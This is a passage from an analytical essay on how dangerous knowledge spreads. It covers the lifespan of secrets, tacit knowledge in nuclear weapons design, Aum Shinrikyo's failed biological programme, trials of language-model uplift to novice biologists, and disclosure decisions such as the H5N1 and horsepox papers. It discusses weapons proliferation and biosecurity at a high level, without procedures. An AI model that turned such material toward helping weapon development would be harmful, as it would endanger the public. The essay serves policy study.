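| Factoring method (RSA) | 1973 | 4 years | Rediscovery |
| GCHQ's priority in public-key cryptography | 1970 | 27 years | Official disclosure |
| Reading list of the Nth Country Experiment | 1967 | Still secret in 2026 | Nothing so far |

The scientific and technical discoveries in the table stayed secret for between a few weeks and six years. Facts about what an organisation had done or read tended to stay secret much longer, probably because outsiders can't find them by experiment or calculation.

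When a secret can get out by several routes, their rates roughly add up. If secrets have a 10 per cent chance each year of getting out through rediscovery and another 10 per cent chance through espionage, about half will be out in a little over three years. Perfect security against spies would extend this to only between six and seven years, because it wouldn't prevent rediscovery.

Eight cases are too few to support an average, and they are not a fair sample, because historians can include a secret discovery only after someone reveals that it existed. If GCHQ had never disclosed its work, the table would have no rows for public-key cryptography, and everyone would regard it as an open discovery of 1976. Agencies or companies may have kept other discoveries secret for decades without anyone outside repeating them.

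This omission could make secrets look much shorter-lived than they are. Suppose that of ten discoveries, four came out after five years each and six are still secret after thirty. Someone who knew only about the first four would conclude that a secret lasts five years. But all ten together were secret for a combined 200 years (4 × 5 + 6 × 30), and four came out, or one for every 50 years of secrecy. If the risk of a secret coming out is constant over time, the average secret in this example lasts about 50 years.

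Officials who know about all ten can make the opposite mistake and count a secret as safe when a foreign intelligence service has already copied it. The Americans made this mistake with the bomb before they uncovered Fuchs. Another secret programme may also have rediscovered the secret independently, and neither side would have any reason to say so.

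## What stands between knowing and doing

Someone who learns a dangerous secret still has to make something with it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a credible bomb from published sources, but they didn't have to buy plutonium, hire machinists or run a factory. The number of able actors, N in the risk formula, may therefore be much smaller than the number of people who have read how a weapon works. The gap depends partly on skill and partly on materials and equipment.

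### Knowledge that people can't write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the designers died without training successors, the world would have uninvented the weapons "in an important (though qualified) sense". They were disagreeing with opponents of nuclear disarmament, who often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

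Their argument depends on the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can write down, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and perhaps nobody can. Most people who ride a bicycle couldn't explain how they do it, and they teach their children by running alongside rather than giving them written instructions. Trades that depend on tacit knowledge usually train newcomers through apprenticeship.

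Explicit knowledge that is widely stored will not disappear short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge can, because skills decay without practice and die with the people who have them. Someone may recover a lost skill, as archaeologists believe they have done with Stone Age flint-working, but without complete instructions, relearning it may be as hard as learning it the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that a break of perhaps two generations in designing and producing nuclear weapons might be enough for the tacit knowledge to be lost. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would still have the diagrams but would have to reinvent much of the craft.

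If they are right, knowledge of the bomb's physics is permanent, as the Pandora image implies, but the ability to build a bomb is only partly so.

### What the weapons designers said

A chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a 1996 collection of essays, gives the fullest version of the evidence. It begins with how badly the wartime physicists underestimated their task. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, saying that the bomb would be easy to design once the plutonium was available. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the project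 had decided to purify plutonium on site, but many were working on engineering problems the physicists had expected to be simple.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, without asking for secret information. By then the designers had the fastest computers in the world and programs of up to a million lines that simulated a nuclear explosion, but they still insisted that the programs could not replace judgement. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield was within 25 per cent of it, and sometimes a program gave the right answer for reasons they couldn't explain. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

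A new weapon designer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s, the United States had about fifty good designers. Production also depended on their judgement. Factories sent the laboratories reports of parts with small nicks and scratches, and designers decided case by case whether the damage mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports per weapon system each month.

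Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and wanted to show that computers could not replace tests, so they had a reason to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A state or group building a crude bomb would need less of this judgement, though nobody interviewed could say how much less.

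### Later bomb programmes

If explicit knowledge were enough, countries that came later should have built the bomb faster than the Americans, especially those with access to an existing design. The chronology in MacKenzie's book suggests that they took longer, though its starting dates are approximate and it includes only countries that have openly tested a device.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
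|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | A little, from Soviet advisers |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

Klaus Fuchs had passed on a description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided that the safest course was to copy it. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

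More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and afterwards they wrote down from memory what they hoped would be a working manual. But nobody on the mission had taken part in every aspect of the work, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it. A 1944 plan called for a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone. The finished bomb also differed from the American one, because the British worried about the safety of assembling the original design in flight.

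Pakistan is a more recent case, though the evidence comes from American officials and press reports. China reportedly gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. One official remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try", and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master the design.

These histories are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of skill. Each country had to produce its own fissile material while it worked on the design, so the total time doesn't show how long the design alone would have taken. The British programme also had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff, and the Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that such records can't establish how many years it takes to design a weapon.

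Some evidence suggests that newcomers can build a bomb without a skill that only experience can give. The first test of every foreign programme appears to have succeeded, although North Korea's, in 2006, had a much smaller yield than expected and may be an exception. The clearest early failures were at the American Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952. Its staff could read Los Alamos's secret documents, but their first two tests failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards. These failures were partly the result of ambition, however, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of design instead of copying a proven one. The hydrogen bomb also seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made the step faster than the Americans had.

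### How far uninvention could go

MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that a country starting now knows how hard the task is and can learn useful skills from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. It can also buy computers, furnaces and measuring instruments that earlier programmes had to invent. Iraq bought a lot of such equipment before the 1991 Gulf War, searched the open literature thoroughly and had plenty of money and trained staff. It still hadn't worked out how to produce fissile material or design a weapon when the war stopped its programme, which suggests that bought equipment removes only part of the need for skill. But in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent.

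The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 gave the hypothesis a partial trial. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, described older designers trying to train successors to maintain weapons that neither could test. The older designers searched filing cabinets for data from the 1950s and 1960s and worried about whether an aging weapon would still work after a change of glue. The United States kept its laboratories open and spent heavily on simulation and experiments, so this case bears on whether skills fade under a test ban, not on what would happen after disarmament.

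Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, later proposed a revision in *Revisiting the Uninvention Hypothesis*. He takes what he calls a transactional view, on which tacit knowledge belongs to the interactions between people rather than being a fixed stock in individual heads. A note that contains everything one machinist needs may be useless to another with different training. On this view, a laboratory can lose the ability to use its own records, even if they are intact, because the people who understood them have left. It can regain some of what it lost if new staff work through the records and redo the experiments. Uninvention then means that starting again gradually becomes harder, more than it means a single loss when the last designer dies.

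The political scientist Ritchie (2023) reaches a similar position in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He places disarmament on a spectrum according to how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components. Further along, it closes the factories, lets the expertise lapse and perhaps gives up civilian reactors as well. He sees a nuclear arsenal as a system of people, institutions, materials and political beliefs that decays without continued funding. But he grants that a disarmed state could probably rebuild its arsenal if it wanted the bomb badly enough to accept any delay or cost. No established nuclear power has disarmed, so the far end of the spectrum is still speculative.

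### Fogbank

One well-documented case of lost know-how involves Fogbank, the code name of a secret material used in the W76, an American warhead carried by submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the material from 1975 to 1989. Around 2000, the government decided to refurbish the ageing warheads and needed more of it.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible for making a material used in nuclear warheads had lost the knowledge of how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. It built a new plant, ran into repeated production problems, explored a substitute material and spent about $69 million on fixing the problems. The first refurbished warheads were about a year late.

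Los Alamos later published its own account of what had gone wrong. The new plant followed the historical process, but its product did not behave like the original. Investigators eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification removed. The original plant had made the material correctly for years partly by luck. Its workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so better apprenticeship would not have been enough to pass on the process.

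Fogbank supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that stopping production for a decade or two can destroy a practical ability, even in the country with the most experience with nuclear weapons. It also supports their qualification, since the United States recovered the ability in less than a decade and ended up understanding the material better than before. But the United States had advantages a newcomer would lack, such as surviving samples to compare with the new product, some written records, a large budget and the certainty that the process had once worked. The loss also affected only one material in one weapon, while the rest of the weapons complex kept operating. A country that had let everything lapse would face many such problems at once.

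### A barrier that slows but does not stop

Governments that want to stop others from building the bomb need to know how long a lack of skill will delay the attempt. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis calls it a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a state with enough money, time and determination will succeed.

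In the 1930s, Dennis notes, physicists at Berkeley published many papers about the cyclotron, their new particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody who had worked at Berkeley. He considers this movement of skilled people even more important than training for passing knowledge on. He doubts that Libya could have done much with the complete bomb-making system it tried to buy from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, because few Libyans, if any, could have operated it, and the country would have depended on Khan for every skill it lacked.

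Intelligence agencies can also overestimate a country's skill. Dennis thinks they misjudged Iraq before 1991 because they assumed it would begin where other nuclear states had left off. Iraq had instead adopted a uranium enrichment method that the United States used during the Second World War and then abandoned.

Dennis suggests that governments try to interrupt learning as well as seize equipment. This could give diplomacy and sanctions time to work, but it would not help against a state that spends twenty years training its own people.

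Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory tended to rely on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine that anyone can learn to use. A technology therefore tends to require less skill as it matures, at least for the parts worth turning into products.

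### Control of materials and equipment

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that control over fissile materials had until then been the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. A government can weigh plutonium, lock it up and send inspectors to check that none is missing, but it can't take an inventory of what engineers know. But a thief or a corrupt official could hand over in one night material that would have taken years to produce, whereas a skill takes time to pass on. Writing soon after the collapse of the Soviet Union, MacKenzie and Spinardi saw alarming but inconclusive signs that controls there had broken down. They noted that if would-be bomb-makers could buy the material, a great deal would depend on how much skill it took to use it.

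Most of the formal system for controlling materials dates from the 1960s and 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons that join it promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on limits to their exports. Governments also intercept shipments. They stopped some of Iraq's purchases before 1991, though Western companies sold it much of what it wanted.

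### Fewer nuclear states than expected

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven with Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. Nautilus counts nine today. Only China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the original four. South Africa also built a small arsenal but later dismantled it.

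The basic principles of the bomb have been public since 1945, yet more than sixty years after Kennedy spoke, there are still fewer nuclear-armed states than the ten he feared by 1970. That is surprising if knowledge spreads until everybody can use it. But Kennedy was warning about what might happen "unless we are successful" in preventing it, and governments acted on the warning, so the low number doesn't show that he was wrong about the danger in 1963.

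The number of nuclear states also depends on whether states that could build a bomb decide to. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan explored or began weapons programmes and gave them up, in some cases under American pressure. Japan and Germany have the industry and expertise to build a bomb and have chosen not to. Governments have kept the number of nuclear states low partly by limiting N in the risk formula and partly by giving capable states reasons not to try.

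R. Scott Kemp, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that controls on supply deserve less credit than governments give them. Wartime uranium enrichment plants were among the largest industrial buildings in the world, but a gas centrifuge plant can be small and use little electricity, which makes it hard to detect. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and concluded that states with modest technical resources had built basic machines without much foreign help. Export controls can't stop a country from making such machines out of ordinary industrial goods. If he is right, most countries without the bomb don't want it enough to build it, and policy should concentrate on their motives.

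Other evidence suggests that building a bomb has not become easy in practice. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they had taken about seventeen years. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames bad management. Many of the later projects belonged to authoritarian governments whose leaders interfered with their scientists and destroyed the professional habits the work depended on. Supply controls also became stricter after 1970, and his figures can't separate their effect from that of bad management. But the figures are evidence against reading Kemp to mean that any state that wants a bomb can quickly have one. Many countries may have the technical ability to build a small centrifuge plant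 and still fail because the project is badly run.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material, so a group that wants them depends much more on skill and organisation. The best-studied attempt was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. It had thousands of members, including science graduates, and a great deal of money, and the police left it largely alone for years. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain harmless to people.

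Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed several of the cult's imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that the cult's rigid hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund, but distorted how they developed. The leader, Shoko Asahara, put loyal followers in charge. The man who ran the biological work had been a graduate student in virology and had no experience of making weapons. Secrecy cut him off from outside specialists who might have spotted his mistakes. Followers also took a personal risk if they reported failure to a leader with supposedly divine powers.

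The cult did better with chemical weapons. Its sarin, a nerve agent, killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier for such groups to master than biological ones. Even so, the subway attack killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped.

Aum's failure is good evidence that money, time and educated members are not enough. It is weaker evidence about how hard biological weapons are for a well-run group, because the cult caused so many of its own problems. The cult was also improving when the police raided it after the subway attack, and it had survived several accidents without giving up. A group that learns by trial and error may fail for years before it succeeds, so its record of failures is little help in predicting how many more attempts it would need.

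### When skills become easier to acquire

In *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued that discussions of bioterrorism often distort the threat by leaving out tacit knowledge. But they also thought that changes in science and technology, particularly information and communications technology, had partly eroded some aspects of the barrier that tacit knowledge poses. A student who would once have had to stand beside an expert can now watch a video of the procedure or ask a question on a forum.

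How far this can go depends on why the knowledge was tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, knowledge that the body acquires through training, and knowledge that a person gains only by belonging to a group. A good reference work, or someone patient enough to answer questions, can supply much of what others left unsaid. Video helps with physical skills, though a viewer still has to practise. None of these gives a small group the habits of a working laboratory, where colleagues notice one another's errors, and Aum lacked those habits more than it lacked books.

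### Does AI remove the barrier?

A language model can answer questions at any hour, adapt its explanations to a beginner and comment on a photograph of a failed experiment. Models also outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory problem-solving. If models could help people as well as a human mentor does, the number of people who can do difficult biological work could rise quickly.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces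 a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The group with model access could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

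So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced people's success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the same model gave an 85 per cent probability that it helped. More participants with AI than without it also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

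The trial is good evidence against the strongest fears about the models of mid-2025, which did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. It is weaker evidence about what a determined group could do with years to spend. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the facility or combine the separate tasks into one project. Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory would be serious obstacles for most groups acting in secret. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

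The details suggest that an inability to teach manual skill doesn't fully explain AI's failure. Growing cells depends heavily on practised hands and a trained eye, and experts had expected beginners to struggle, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits Revill and Jefferson's point about communications technology. Participants found assembling DNA much harder. For that task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners couldn't tell. These are errors of explicit knowledge, where better models could help most, so the trial may reflect the limits of the 2025 models more than the limits of AI.

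*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Access to language models roughly quadrupled beginners' odds of a correct answer, raising their accuracy from roughly 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On one programming task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a long written exercise in virology, where beginners with and without the models scored about the same. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the laboratory trial. People who used it to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. At least for beginners, an advantage in planning does not carry over in full to the laboratory.

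Developers' more recent assessments concern well-resourced users rather than beginners. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it thought the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A company's judgement of its own model is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but no laboratory trial of beginners using a 2026 model seems to have been published. The two findings are compatible. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained researchers gain more from AI than beginners do because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, AI may increase the danger from people who already have a laboratory and some training well before it enables someone with neither to make a weapon.

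## Withholding a scientific finding

Scientists can't take back a method once they publish it, and more people will be able to use it in ten years than can today if laboratory skills keep getting easier to acquire. Scientists and journal editors therefore sometimes consider withholding all or part of a finding.

### Between silence and full publication

The strictest way to contain a dangerous finding is not to publish it. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people feared that someone could make smallpox resistant to its vaccine too. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that stories circulated of other scientists who had obtained a surprising and possibly dangerous result, thrown out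 their virus stocks and published nothing. Their silence would have kept anyone from copying them, but it would also have left other laboratories at risk of making the same virus by accident. This risk was largely why the Australian government decided that publishing the mousepox paper was safer.

Authors have four main options between silence and full publication. They can delay a paper until a vaccine or other protection is ready. They can redact it, publishing the conclusion without the details needed to repeat the work. They can give those details only to vetted readers. Or they can tell defenders first, as software researchers usually do when they find a security flaw. The researchers report the flaw privately to the company that makes the program and publish after the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed, often 90 days.

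Authors can combine these options. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for AI safety research: full release, release with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. A team that delays release would immediately disclose that it is withholding material and explain why.

Each option depends on a different condition. Redaction works only against readers who can't fill in the gaps, and vetted access requires someone to screen applicants. Telling defenders first is most useful when they can act quickly. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine maker may need months or years to protect the same number of people.

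### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people and did not spread easily among them, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. Both teams used ferrets, in which flu resembles human flu in some ways, and both had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature.

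The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. Six years earlier, the board had unanimously recommended full publication of the 1918 flu paper. This time it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the advice as non-binding and promised that the government would find a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal authority over what the journals published.

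Members of the board explained their reasons in a January 2012 statement, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare for the possibility. But the details might help someone build a virus that killed more people than the 1918 flu. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard because the warning was valuable, but wanted to remove the data hazard. It called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The same month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in such research, which they later extended to about a year.

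The advice to redact lasted only three months. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. If the journals printed the redacted versions, somebody would have to decide which laboratories could see the rest, send it to them around the world and keep it confidential. The group concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough and that redaction was not viable for these two papers. It preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the research to the public.

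Some participants also argued that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the missing details, because the methods were not new. This is a good reason to doubt that redaction would have stopped a well-equipped state laboratory, but a group with modest skills might not have been able to fill in the gaps.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revisions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. New information from the researchers had persuaded the majority that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread between ferrets through the air. New data from the field suggested that laboratories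 monitoring bird flu could use the mutations as warning signs. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself and would become less willing to cooperate.

The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's paper showed. They thought his modified viruses did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain, so the paper could soon help someone do harm. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would be of much immediate use for surveillance, because H5N1 might evolve differently in nature and existing systems were too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread.

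All 18 voting members of the board wanted the government to create a way of sharing sensitive findings with selected researchers. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to the people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job. The board may have changed its mind partly because it now thought the papers less dangerous and partly because there was no way to carry out the policy it had first recommended.

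The Scientist reported that NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted the licence later that month. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

By the time the board first met, nobody could have hidden that H5N1 could become contagious between mammals. Fouchier had announced it at a conference, and the board wanted the public to know. But relatively few people knew the specific mutations and methods. Withholding these details could have kept them from groups unable to find them independently, though perhaps only for a few years, since the board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments.

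### Botulinum and horsepox

In 2013, researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They said existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They asked the Journal of Infectious Diseases to let them publish without putting the toxin's gene sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed because there was no antitoxin yet.

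Withholding the sequence made it harder for someone without the bacterium to produce this particular toxin, but the sequences of other botulinum toxins, which are also extremely poisonous, were already public. The extra danger therefore depended almost entirely on the claim that antitoxins would fail, which was wrong. When other laboratories received the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. A different team had already published the bacterium's genome in late 2014.

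The secrecy therefore prevented little harm, although the researchers who withheld the sequence could not have known this in 2013. If they had been right about the antitoxins, a year's delay could have been valuable, as long as the people developing a new antitoxin had the sequence in the meantime. Lewis and colleagues point out that restricting access to the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on countermeasures.

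In January 2018, the Canadian virologist David Evans and two colleagues published a full account in PLOS ONE of how they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people and may be extinct in nature, but it is a close relative of smallpox. A vaccination campaign had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially still hold the virus. Evans's team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, whose genome had been public since the 1990s.

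Withholding the horsepox paper could not have concealed that such a virus was possible to make. Another team had built the much smaller poliovirus in 2002, Evans had told a WHO committee about the horsepox work in 2016, and Science had reported it in 2017. But withholding the paper could have kept its practical account of how to build such a large virus from becoming public. Experts could have worked much of it out, but a less experienced group would have made more mistakes and needed more time. Even a small reduction in its chance of success might have been worthwhile, because most people alive today have never been vaccinated against smallpox.

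### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations for handling dangerous findings in biology:

1. Try to predict which work will produce a hazardous finding before anyone does it.
2. Work out how much the information would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones.
3. Disclose it in the way that puts the bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with the good ones.

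They also suggest how to judge the size of a hazard. When a weapon requires several pieces of information, the most dangerous piece to publish is the one hardest to discover. A finding is more dangerous if it makes up for something attackers lack, such as money or skill. It may also become more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. If scientists can't tell how dangerous a finding is, they should be more cautious, since underestimating a catastrophic risk is worse than overestimating it.

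Whether to publish an easily discovered fact also depends on who the attackers are likely to be. A few highly skilled attackers probably know it already, so publishing it mainly helps everyone else. But publishing could be a mistake if there are many attackers and most are unskilled, because most of them would never have found it by themselves.

In the horsepox case, the first recommendation would have moved the decision to the start of the project. The team set out to build a relative of smallpox, so its funder and university could have foreseen the hazard before the work began. Reviewers could have asked whether the vaccine required a synthetic virus, since a natural sample existed in an American collection.

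The second recommendation counts against full publication. The main potential benefit was the vaccine, and a company can develop and test a vaccine without telling the public how it made the first sample. Publication gave governments clear evidence that they should regulate DNA synthesis more closely, but the announcement alone had already given them most of it. The method was most useful to vaccine researchers and to anyone who wanted to make smallpox.

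Under the third recommendation, the researchers could have published their results on the vaccine's safety and effectiveness, described the method privately to DNA-synthesis companies and health authorities, and shared it with vetted laboratories that had a reason to use it. But in 2018, as in 2012, no established body existed to do the vetting.

American policy has partly followed the first recommendation. Since 2012, federal agencies have had to review proposals for certain experiments on a list of dangerous agents, and Epstein notes that this rule would have covered the H5N1 studies. It would not have covered the horsepox study, because horsepox was not on the list and a private company paid for the work, which was done in Canada. A 2013 framework for H5N1 added that a laboratory could make a more contagious virus only if the virus could also evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the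 framework's most important criterion, because research on a virus that could never arise in nature creates the danger it is supposed to help prevent. He criticises the government's 2024 policy for leaving it out.

In 2020, AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied the second recommendation's question by asking when publishing AI research would help people misuse it more than it would help others prevent the misuse. They compared AI with older fields such as computer security. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it, while its help to defenders depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to spread.

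Publishing a discovery helps defenders more in some fields than in others, so Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting the disclosure habits of computer security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have an 80 per cent chance of already knowing about a software flaw and the software's maker has a 10 per cent chance. Publication raises the attackers' chance by 20 percentage points and the maker's by 90, and the maker can then send everyone a fix. If attackers and health officials each have a 5 per cent chance of knowing about a new way to make a virus dangerous, publication raises both chances by 95 points, but the officials may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

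The H5N1 papers are hard to judge in this way because there were two dangers, a deliberate pandemic and a natural one. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as a bad actor. Publishing the mutations could help a terrorist, but withholding them could make it harder to spot a dangerous strain in birds before it caused a pandemic. Someone who thought a natural pandemic much more likely than a deliberate one could favour publication while agreeing with the dissenters about the risk of misuse.

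### Warnings that attract attention

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is the best-known evidence that a warning can be a hazard. In late 2001, the American journalist Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that members of the group had used. It held an April 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, discussed chemical and biological weapons with a colleague. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they would be to make. American officials had been warning about them in public. In 1997, for example, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television while describing the threat of anthrax. After the memo, al-Qaeda started a small biological programme in Afghanistan.

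The memo is unusually direct evidence, because Zawahiri was explaining his interest to a colleague and did not expect outsiders to read it. Lewis and colleagues go further and write that American concern prompted the programme. But other events may also have drawn al-Qaeda's attention to such weapons, especially Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, which was reported worldwide. The programme is not known to have produced a usable weapon before the American invasion ended it, so the warnings seem to have given al-Qaeda a motive and a direction but not the skill to make one.

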